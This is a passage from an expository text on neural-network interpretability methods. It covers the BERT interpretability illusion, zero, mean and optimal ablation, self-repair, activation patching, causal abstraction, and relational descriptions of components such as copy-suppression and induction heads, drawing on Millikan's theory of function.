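The cue-reader came with a label because the example was made up, but a real network has thousands or millions of unlabelled parts, and researchers have to work out what a given part does. They usually choose a behaviour and some inputs, observe when a component is active, remove it, replace its activity with its activity on another input, and then test a stated hypothesis about the computation. Even if they do every step carefully, they can identify the wrong function, often because their inputs were too similar.

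### Choosing the behaviour and the inputs

One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", a good language model predicts "Anna". Researchers measure how strongly the model favours the right name by subtracting the logit for "Tom" from the logit for "Anna". Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. Much of this work uses GPT-2 Small, an early language model that is small enough to analyse in detail.

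Only the names vary in such prompts, so it is fairly easy to trace which parts of the model handle them. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that experiments on such prompts support no claims about the model's behaviour on other prompts. IOI sentences are a tiny fraction of the text GPT-2 learned from, so finding out what a component does on training inputs in general requires a sample of that text in roughly its natural proportions.

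### Observing when the component is active

The easiest way to study a component is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can be badly misleading. They ran sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at neuron 221 in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those in which someone took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

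A researcher with only the Quora data would have called it a song neuron. To see how common the problem was, the team used four collections containing 624,712 sentences. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a component's top ten or a random ten. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons they judged, but in only 14% of the random sets, so most of the patterns were real. However, the patterns differed between collections, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

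As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried 33 random directions, which are mixtures of neurons with arbitrary weights, and both annotators found patterns for 82% of them. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the network uses that neuron for anything. Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection of sentences in its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to be neighbours, which tend to share a topic.

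BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. For each neuron and common word, the team checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activity rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would give 1.7% in one dataset and almost nothing in all four. The team recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. Even then, observation shows only what a component responds to, and later parts of the network may not use its output.

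### Removing the component

Ablation replaces the component's output to test whether the rest of the network depends on it. Common replacements are zero, the component's mean output over a set of inputs, and its output on another input picked at random (resample ablation).

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the cue-reader outputs 1 for a stamp and 0 for no stamp. Later parts answer "yes" if they receive more than 0.5, "no" if less, and guess at exactly 0.5. As before, half the patients at the training hospitals are sick and the stamp is right 95% of the time. Here, that rate holds for both sick and healthy patients.

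| Replacement for the component's output | Accuracy on sick patients | Accuracy on healthy patients | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Zero | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Mean over all training scans (0.5) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Output on a random training scan | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean over stamped scans only (1) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The opposite output | 5% | 5% | 5% |

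On a balanced sample, most of these replacements give the component a contribution of 45 points. If the researcher tests only sick patients, zero ablation gives 95 points, whereas the mean over stamped scans gives −5, as if the component did harm.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such results by distinguishing deletion from spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input, while spoofing replaces it with false information. Zero spoofs here because the later parts treat zero as "no stamp". Li and Janson search for the constant that damages the model's performance least, reasoning that any further damage from other replacements must come from spoofing. They tried this on GPT-2 Small with IOI prompts. For the median component, the damage from the best constant was 11.1% of the damage from zero, 33.0% of that from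 the mean and 17.7% of that from resampling. If they are right, ordinary ablations of that model mostly measured spoofing. But the best constant is fitted to the chosen inputs, so a narrow sample is still a problem.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two matched inputs with opposite answers and define the dose of a replacement value $v$ as

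$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the component's two natural values and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner input minus its value on the input itself. A dose of $+1$ changes nothing, $0$ removes the difference between the two answers, and $-1$ replaces the signal with its opposite. Zero ablation of the cue-reader on a stamped scan gives $2(0.5 - 0)/(0 - 1) = -1$, a full reversal. On an unstamped scan it gives $+1$, so the "ablation" does nothing at all. The researcher thinks of this as a single procedure, but the data determine how strong it is on each input.

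In some models, it makes little difference whether a component's output is replaced with zero or with its mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on removing the five attention heads that mattered most for school mathematics problems in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, against about 6% for five random heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods across seven models. The performance drops had a correlation of 0.988 or higher in five of them, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models had mean activations very close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same, while GPT-2's means were often well away from zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means because zero is an arbitrary value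 for a component.

Zero and mean ablation also measure different things. Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the variation that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies heads that emerge when models are trained to reason, uses zero ablation because mean ablation hardly distinguished the "reasoning" heads from a comparison set. Mean-ablating either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper therefore treats its zero-ablation results only as evidence that the model needs those heads, as tested by switching them off completely.

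Another limit of ablation, whatever the replacement, is that it can show whether a model uses a concept but not how, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Copy suppression: a head with a misleading label

On IOI prompts, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of the correct name, so it seemed to hurt the model's performance. Researchers called heads of this kind "negative name movers". In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what the head does on ordinary text. They searched OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, for places where mean-ablating the head made the model's predictions worse.

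They found that the head corrects for earlier layers' tendency to predict words that have already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They sampled cases from the 5% where the head had the largest effect, and 80% of the sampled cases fitted this description.

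The weights support it too. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head push that same token down so strongly that it is among the ten most suppressed. And for 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends most strongly to earlier occurrences of that token. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

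$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the altered predictions and the original ones. The result was 76.9%, which leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. The description also doesn't cover exactly when the head acts or how strongly, but it is still unusually complete for a language model component.

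In the IOI example, earlier heads predict "Anna", a name that has already appeared, so the head suppresses it. "Anna" is the correct answer here, so the head makes the prediction worse. On the training text as a whole, the same input-output map improves predictions. The old label accurately described the head's behaviour on the prompts that researchers had used, but misdescribed its function.

### Self-repair: why a small effect need not mean no function

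Removing a component often does less damage than expected because other parts partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they calculated how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

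For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the preferred answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, although the fall should be at least that large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more, and it made some late blocks of neurons that normally lower the logit lower it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that normally adds 10 to the logit therefore lowers it by only about 3.

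So a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component has no role. In the extreme case of the two identical cue-readers, removing either one changed nothing. It helps to also measure a component's direct contribution and to remove suspected backups together with it.

It is less clear why a network can compensate for missing layers, since nobody removes them in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can compensate. Copy suppression suggests that the repair may be partly a side effect. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the right name in IOI, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair, because the name was no longer strongly predicted and they had less to suppress.

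Ahmad and colleagues extend this explanation to self-repair in general. They gave four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, statements to judge true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons by measured doses and recorded the contribution $E$ of 81 later directions. For 68 of them it followed a sloping line:

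$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. In 52 of the 68 the slope $\gamma$ was negative, which means that the direction was already working against the signal in the undamaged model. When the signal weakened, so did the opposition. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on IOI behaved in the same way. A part that switched on only in an emergency would instead stay flat and then rise.

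If this holds up, "repair" is a misleading name, and there is less reason to think that training selected those parts to act as backups. But the main experiment covers only one true-or-false task, and the team chose its 81 directions because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

### Swapping in activity from another input

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one component's activity. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting that component's activity with the saved activity. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark.

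The contrast between the two inputs determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead find the parts that track the language. A component that only detects that the answer should be a place would show up in neither experiment, because the answer is a place in every prompt. For the X-ray network, a researcher could patch between two copies of one scan, with and without a stamp. Patching between scans of a typical sick patient and a typical healthy one would change the stamp and the disease together, so the researcher couldn't tell a stamp detector from a disease detector.

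The direction of the swap matters too. Putting activity from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary. If a later component needs signals from both A and B, spoiling either signal breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either signal is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but spoiling only one has no effect. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow contrasts between prompts to explore, and a wide range of prompts to confirm that a proposed circuit is complete.

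Patching still creates an artificial state, with one part of the network responding to the Louvre and the rest to the Colosseum. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push a network's activity outside its natural range. Sometimes this is harmless because later parts of the network are insensitive to the difference, but it can also activate "hidden pathways" that are inactive in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes the resulting danger that an intervention produces exactly the output the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. The 2025 paper offers a way to reduce the divergence in simple settings, but no general test for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

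### Testing a stated hypothesis about the computation

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple algorithm correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it in *Causal Abstraction* with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

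Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of neurons stores whether the second pair matches. The network receives two squares, then a triangle and a pentagon, and answers "false". The researcher overwrites the group's activity with its activity from an input whose second pair did match. According to the algorithm, the answer should change to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This test is more demanding than ablation because the hypothesis has to predict the new answer, not just a loss of performance.

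In trained networks, the variable rarely corresponds to a distinct group of neurons. Researchers often use a supervised search, which adjusts one or more directions until swapping activations along them produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, warn that a variable found this way may exist only on the inputs used to find it. More powerful searches carry a greater risk of overfitting. They discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues about the extreme case where the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Under mild conditions, a network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for it.

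The X-ray network shows that even a simple mapping can mislead. Suppose a researcher searches for a "disease" variable using scans from the training hospitals and finds the cue-reader. After each swap, the network's answer follows the stamp on the scan that supplied the signal. That stamp matches the disease 95% of the time, so the hypothesis scores 95%. Held-out scans from the same hospitals would give the same score and wouldn't expose the mistake, whereas scans from the new hospital would give a score of 10%.

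Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even an odd mapping as a way to control the network on the inputs studied, but they want an explanation to also predict how the network behaves on other inputs. This is a good reason to prefer simple mappings and to test the variable on shifted inputs.

### Evidence about training history

All of these tests examine the finished network. They can support a claim about a component's causal role on stated inputs, but a claim about its selected-effect function is a claim about why training kept it. Elber-Dorozko makes a similar point about neuroscience in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, using the example of thermometers. People use mercury in them because it expands when heated, but their use of it doesn't explain why it expands.

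A component's structure can still give a clue to its history. In fruit flies, the neurons that track which way the animal is facing form a physical ring, arranged by direction. In mice, the neurons are scattered, and a ring appears only in a statistical analysis. Both could play the same causal role, but Elber-Dorozko argues that the fly's layout is much harder to explain without a history of selection for tracking direction. The weights of the copy-suppressing head may be similar, since a pattern that holds across most of a large vocabulary is unlikely to be an accident. But we can't tell from the weights which benefit led training to produce that pattern.

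McDougall and colleagues don't settle why the head formed, but they offer three speculative explanations. It may have formed to curb overconfidence, to undo naive copying by earlier heads, or to cancel a side effect of GPT-2 using the same weights to represent input words and to predict output words. They also found weaker copy suppression in models that don't share these weights, so the third explanation can't fully account for it.

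Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training, would help to decide between the other explanations. McDougall and colleagues propose checking whether the suppressing heads form when other heads begin to copy, and whether a newly forming head helps most where the model was extremely confident of a wrong word. If suppression appeared well before any copying, the copying explanation would be hard to defend. If the two appeared together, that would be only weak support for it, because many things change together during training.

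Retraining with the relevant data removed is a more direct test. For the cue-reader, this means training a new network on the same scans with the stamps shuffled, so that they match the diagnosis only half the time. If the component had influence because the stamps agreed with the disease, the new network should give stamps no weight. A fair comparison needs several runs from different random starting weights, and control runs with an equally large but irrelevant change to the data. The researcher also has to search each new network, because a similar component may turn up in a different place.

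Starting from a checkpoint instead tests whether the agreement also keeps the component in place. In the simplified model of the previous section, the weight $v$ on the signal had settled at 0.90. With shuffled stamps, each step shrinks $v$ by a fraction $\eta$, so if $\eta = 0.01$, it falls to about 0.33 after 100 steps. If the component outputs 0 when there is no stamp, deleting every stamped scan would instead leave $v$ at 0.90 however long training continued, because no remaining scan would change it. The component's survival would then be no evidence that training was keeping it for some other purpose.

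## Describing the function by relation or by category

A researcher who knows how a component behaves on training inputs still has to describe that behaviour, and the description determines what would count as the same function on untested inputs. For example, if a chameleon has spent its life on green leaves, "its skin turns green" and "its skin turns the colour of whatever it sits on" both fit everything it has done so far. If it then moves to a grey rock and stays green, its skin has kept its function under the first description but not the second.

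A categorial description names a fixed class of outcome, such as "turns green", while a relational description, such as "matches whatever it sits on", makes the right outcome depend on the context. Many labels for network components are categorial, such as "fires on dogs", but a relational description fits some of the best-understood components much better.

### Nouns and subjects

Grammar illustrates this distinction clearly. "Noun" is a category, so a dictionary can list "dog" as a noun without quoting a sentence. "Subject" is a relation between a phrase and the sentence it appears in. "The dog" is the subject in "The dog chased the cat" and the object in "The cat chased the dog", so a reader needs to see the sentence to tell which it is.

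Category and function vary independently. A noun phrase can be a subject or an object, and something that isn't a noun phrase can also be a subject, as in "To live alone is hard". One phrase can have two functions at once. In "Tom persuaded Maria to leave", "Maria" is the object of "persuaded" and the understood subject of "leave". A linguist who treated "subject" and "object" as categories, like "noun", would have to put "Maria" in both categories.

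Generative grammar, which analyses a sentence as a tree of nested phrases, avoids this by defining functions by position in the tree, without extra labels. Roughly, the subject is the noun phrase directly inside the sentence, and the object is the noun phrase directly inside the verb phrase. But relational descriptions still need categories, because a relation has to hold between things of some kind. These definitions, for example, use the categories noun phrase, verb phrase and sentence.

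Linguists test whether two expressions can play the same role by substituting one for the other and checking whether the sentence still works. "It" or "whoever left the gate open" can replace "the dog" in "The dog chased the cat". Similarly, replacing a heart with a mechanical pump shows that the heart's role doesn't require muscle. But a successful substitution shows a shared role only in that context. For example, "it" can replace "the dog" but not the "dog" in "the old dog".

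### Functions that depend on a given thing

Millikan's history-based theory covers both kinds of function. Hearts, wings and hammers are supposed to produce the same kind of effect every time, while cameras and blood pressure gauges are supposed to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains Millikan's terms using the chameleon, assuming that its colour changes are for camouflage (they may also be social signals).

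- The cells that rearrange the skin's pigment have a *relational* function, which is to produce a colour that matches what the animal is sitting on.
- The thing it is sitting on at the moment, such as a leaf, is the *adaptor*.
- Given a green leaf as adaptor, the cells have the *adapted* function of producing green.
- The green skin has a *derived* function, which it takes over from the cells that produced it: hiding the chameleon from predators.

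The same function can therefore require an output that no ancestor produced. The notation $R(y, b)$ means that the output $y$ matches the adaptor $b$.

1. Ancestral chameleons sat on green leaves and brown bark, and selection favoured the ones whose skin matched.
2. The function that results from this history is to produce a $y$ such that $R(y, b)$.
3. A chameleon climbs onto a grey rock, so $b$ is now grey.
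4. Its skin should therefore turn grey, even if no chameleon has ever been grey before.

The history and the function in step 2 haven't changed. The new requirement follows from that function and the new value of $b$. It holds even if the chameleon's pigments cannot make grey, in which case the skin has a function that it fails to perform.

Millikan's other example is the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. Following Roloff's analysis, the functions line up like this:

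| Function of the mechanism that produces dances | The same function when the nectar is to the southeast | Function of the dance itself |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location | Produce this particular dance | None, because the dance is the product |
| Make other bees fly towards the nectar | Make them fly southeast | Make them fly southeast |
| Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar |

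A product acquires only those of its producer's functions that lie further along the same chain. The mechanism gets bees to the nectar by producing a dance, so the dance acquires the function of getting them there. The production process only has to roughly resemble the Normal one, so a dance with the wrong angle still has the function of sending bees to the nectar, just as a false belief is still a belief.

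Garson finds it inelegant to explain new functions by adding a distinction between direct and derived ones. Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of a relational function in a particular setting, so anyone who accepts relational functions has already accepted them. This reply seems right, and it also applies to Garson's own theory, in which something can gain a function by persisting because of what it does.

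Garson also objects that bees can vary the angle, speed, time and place of a dance, but no such variation could make a dance refer to communism. Roloff replies that this is a limit of bee dances, not of relational functions in general, because the human capacity to form concepts can take almost anything as its adaptor, including democracy. Both points can be true, since each relational function has its own range of possible adaptors. A description of the function that omits this range is incomplete.

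### A stamp detector and an induction head

The cue-reader's behaviour is simple to describe by category: it signals "yes" for images with a stamp. The class of stamped images is the same at every hospital, and the component can detect them without any other information from the context.

An induction head is different. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. It needs help from a head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position a record of the token just before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the sequence A B C A B as an example:

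| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record of the previous token | none | A | B | C | A |

At position 5, the model has to predict the next token. The current token is B, so the induction head attends to position 3, whose record contains B. The head then copies the token at that position, C, into the prediction. The matching depends only on the record, so C determines what the head copies but not where it attends.

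In Millikan's terms, the relational function is to promote whatever token followed the current one earlier in the text. The adaptor is the token at position 3, and the adapted function is to promote C. A categorial description of the same behaviour would have to list every case, such as promoting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has occurred. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a complete list would have about 2.5 billion entries.

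Researchers identify induction heads with random tokens, because a model cannot have learned in training which one comes next. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens, repeated once, and gives each head an induction score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a(N+k \to k+1)$$

Here $a(p \to q)$ is the share of the head's attention at position $p$ that goes to position $q$. The token at position $N+k$ repeats the one at position $k$, so position $k+1$ comes just after the current token's earlier occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly over all the text so far would score less than 0.001. The score measures only where a head attends, whereas Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to.

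Random tokens are a severe distribution shift, since almost no training text looks like them. The relational description still specifies what an induction head should do at every token in the second half of the sequence, and induction heads do it. Olsson and colleagues therefore say that these heads can in some sense work out of distribution, as long as patterns early in the text are representative of what comes later.

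That condition matters. Suppose that without the head, a model gives B a probability of 10% after the second A, and that the head raises it to 50% and scales down every other token in proportion. If B does come next, the logarithm of the correct token's probability rises by $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If something else comes next, it falls by $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$. When a share $r$ of pairs repeat, the average gain is

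$$1.61r - 0.59(1-r) = 2.20r - 0.59$$

which is positive only if $r$ is above about 27%. In a text where pairs repeat less often than that, the head promotes exactly the token it should and still makes the predictions worse. It resembles a bee that dances correctly for a flower patch that someone has just mown. The head performs the early part of its function, promoting the token that followed last time, but not the later part, which is to improve the prediction.

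Substituting a different part can also test a description of function. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a purpose-built copying head. On repeated sequences of 128 random tokens, the rest of such a model contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the models with the copying head copied better. That head had apparently taken over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. This is weaker evidence than replacing a heart with a pump would provide, because the researchers trained the models with the new head instead of putting it into a finished one. Still, the result suggests that quite different parts can fill the same role.

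Evidence from training agrees with the random-token test. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) calculated how much attention each head gives, on average, from one type of token to another. This average describes attention almost entirely by category, because it depends on which tokens are present and ignores what followed them earlier in the text. Early in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing every head with its average left the loss on real text unchanged. Around the time induction appeared, the replacement began to increase the loss. This shows that the models had begun to depend on something in the context that the averages leave out, though the timing doesn't prove that induction heads were responsible.

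### Information stored by reference

Relations also matter for what a direction in a network represents. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a problem with the common idea that a network represents a scene by adding up one direction for each thing in it. A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would have the same sum.

One remedy is to transform each item according to its role before adding. If $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ the one underneath, the network can store

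$$r = Ax + By$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two different matrices. In the simplest case, $A$ writes to the first two of four numbers and $B$ to the last two, with "duck" before "capybara" in each pair. A duck on a capybara is then $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, and a capybara on a duck is $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. A researcher who tested the first number only on pictures of a duck standing on something would call it a duck detector. It is actually zero for a duck underneath a capybara. In a real network, the two sets of directions would probably overlap, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

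One concept can correspond to several directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one. "Toxic" then has one direction for the current token and another for the previous token. A developer who finds and subtracts only one of these may not stop the model from writing toxic text. Wattenberg and Viégas emphasise that the argument is conjectural, but they point to a language model in which researchers found one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for all English prepositions.

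Binding vectors are a more extreme case. Suppose a text says "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Lima." To answer a question about Anna, the model has to keep track of which city goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that some models do this with something like the shared ID numbers in a database. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe it, a matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ extracts an ID from the representation of each token, and tokens $t_i$ and $t_j$ belong together when

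$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_j$$

"Anna" and "Paris" might both carry the ID $(3, 1)$, while "Tom" and "Lima" carry $(-2, 4)$. In the next text, $(3, 1)$ might link a dog to its owner. The ID refers to nothing by itself and only marks which things belong together, by being the same for those things and different for others.

The inputs that gave the first number its highest values might have nothing in common, and any label based on them would then be a coincidence. The relational description allows a sharp test. If a researcher swaps the IDs of "Paris" and "Lima" and changes nothing else about the two words, the model should say that Anna lives in Lima. The usual methods for finding meaningful directions look for vectors that recur with the same meaning, so they could miss such IDs entirely.

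### What induction heads do in ordinary text

Tests on random tokens show that a head can carry out a relation, but not how often it does so in the text that models normally receive, or whether that relation best describes what it does there.

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend as the model processes passages from four novels. About 60% of attention went to "sinks", such as the start-of-text marker, which heads attend to when they have nothing useful to retrieve. Of the remainder, the classic induction pattern accounted for only 1.7%, and a variant that matches on the model's internal state accounted for another 1.7%. Almost every head mixed several patterns.

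A small share of attention can still have a large effect on predictions, and Oskin did not remove the induction heads to measure their effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports ablations over texts of 4,096 tokens. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position in the text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads, which carry information about the task at hand, largely levelled off after an early rise. The continued growth for induction heads would be expected from the relational description, since later tokens more often have an earlier occurrence to copy from.

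But "copy what followed this word last time" isn't quite right for novels. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a word like "the" has many earlier occurrences with different successors, so a list of past successors is not enough to predict the next one. Oskin picked out sixteen heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word, and predicted the model's next word by copying what followed the occurrence they attended to. Adding this rule to a simple word-based predictor raised its agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 points for always copying from the latest occurrence.

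The heads evidently selected among earlier occurrences of the current word, and longer matches attracted more attention. A position that followed a two-word match received more than twice the attention of one that followed a one-word match. But match length doesn't fully explain the selection. Oskin looked at cases where the heads' selection gave the right word and the longest match gave the wrong one. In about four-fifths of these, the selected occurrence shared none of its immediately preceding words with the current passage. In one such case, the heads completed "said the" with "sergeant" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. A better description might be "copy what followed this word the last time the same scene or person came up", which is still relational but much harder to state precisely.

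*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can produce smoothed estimates, and that strict counting of past successors is the limiting case where the attention weights are very large. This gives a mathematical reason to expect something looser than exact copying. If "San" has been followed by "Francisco" three times and "Diego" once, strict counting gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, while a smoothed estimate would leave some probability for "Jose".

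The importance of induction heads for learning from context in general is less certain. Olsson and colleagues argued that they might account for most of it. Their evidence was causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. They also showed that some heads which copy random sequences help with translation and with matching abstract patterns. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) makes the broad claim look doubtful. It describes a training method that leaves selected positions out of the loss to discourage copying. Accuracy on random repeated sequences fell by 66% compared with ordinary training, yet the model still learned to do more abstract tasks from examples in its context. Ordinary models may still use induction heads for such tasks, but evidently a model can learn the tasks with much less copying.

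Even the copying depends partly on components that researchers don't label. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts random tokens when they repeat. Ablating the five heads with recognisable induction behaviour removed 60.8% of this gain. Much of the rest depended on other components, although ablating these one at a time seemed to have almost no effect. "Copies what followed last time" may therefore describe a circuit well even where it doesn't fully describe any one head.

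### Where relational descriptions go wrong

A relational description is attractive mainly because it specifies what a component should do on new inputs. But researchers can find a relation to fit any finite record of behaviour, and with enough freedom in choosing it, they can make the component count as either succeeding or failing.

Suppose a researcher describes the cue-reader as "reporting whatever the staff concluded about the patient". This fits the training hospitals, where a stamp meant suspicion. At the new hospital a stamp usually means the all-clear, so by this description the cue-reader should output "no" for stamped scans, and it fails because it outputs "yes". If another researcher describes it as "reporting whether the staff singled the scan out for a stamp", it works perfectly at the training hospitals and the new one. Both descriptions name a relation to the staff, and both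 fit the training scans.

The description of the induction head has the same problem once the match no longer has to be exact. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads complete patterns with something *similar* to what followed something *similar* to the current token. Unless the researcher fixes the measure of similarity in advance, hardly any result would count against this description. If the text contains "white cat" and the head promotes "dog" after "black", the result seems to confirm the description, because black is like white and a dog is like a cat. But if the head had promoted "sky" instead, the researcher could have cited "dark cloud" from another paragraph.

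Examining the mechanism helps in choosing between the two descriptions. If the chameleon's pigment cells adjust continuously to the light reflected from below, "matches the background" describes its behavior much better than "turns green or brown". In small models without the neuron layers of larger ones, Olsson and colleagues could read the matching and copying operations directly from the weights. They also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its *position*, and the induction head then attends one place further along. Two mechanisms can thus implement the same relation on ordinary inputs but could behave differently on unusual ones, for instance where something disturbs the position information.

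A relational description also doesn't specify what a component should do when the thing it relates to is missing. For example, "match what it is sitting on" specifies no colour for a chameleon in mid-fall. The same gap arises for an induction head whenever the current token is new to the text, and what the head does then can matter. In some layers of Mistral-7B, Oskin spread the attention that a head normally places on sinks over the last 64 tokens instead, which did more damage than switching the head off. Contributing almost nothing at the right moments is therefore part of the head's function, and a description has to include it explicitly: "promote what followed this token earlier; if nothing did, leave the prediction alone".

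Sometimes a supposed relation is little more than a position. In "The vase broke" and "The child coughed", both noun phrases are subjects, but the child did something while something happened to the vase. Similarly, "this head passes information from the early layers to the late ones" describes where the head sits in the network but not what it passes on. The opposite mistake is to leave out the position. Daniel, a fellow in an agent foundations programme, notes in a dialogue on LessWrong that a neuron's weights and activation aren't enough to determine what the activation means, because that also depends on where the neuron sits in the network. Daniel's example of a useful relational concept is "behind", which applies to cats and houses alike, so it must leave out the particular objects, but it still specifies how they are arranged.

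Some components don't need a relational description. Image networks contain neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation, and "detects this kind of curve" seems to describe them well. The orientation is relative to the edges of the image, but specifying that adds nothing unless someone rotates the camera, and even then the neuron responds to the same pattern in the image as before. The copy suppression head does need a relational description, because the category in its old label, names, came from the researchers' prompts.

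### Finding inputs that separate the descriptions

The choice between the two kinds of description is partly empirical. A researcher can write down both descriptions before looking at new results, then search for inputs on which their predictions differ.

Suppose a head promotes "Potter" after "Harry" in a collection of stories about Harry Potter. We can describe its function by category, as promoting "Potter" after "Harry", or by relation, as promoting whatever followed the current token earlier and doing nothing if that token is new.

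| Text so far | Categorial prediction | Relational prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter … Harry | Potter | Potter |
| Harry Styles … Harry | Potter | Styles |
| Harry (first occurrence) | Potter | No effect |
| blim quorp … blim | No effect | quorp |

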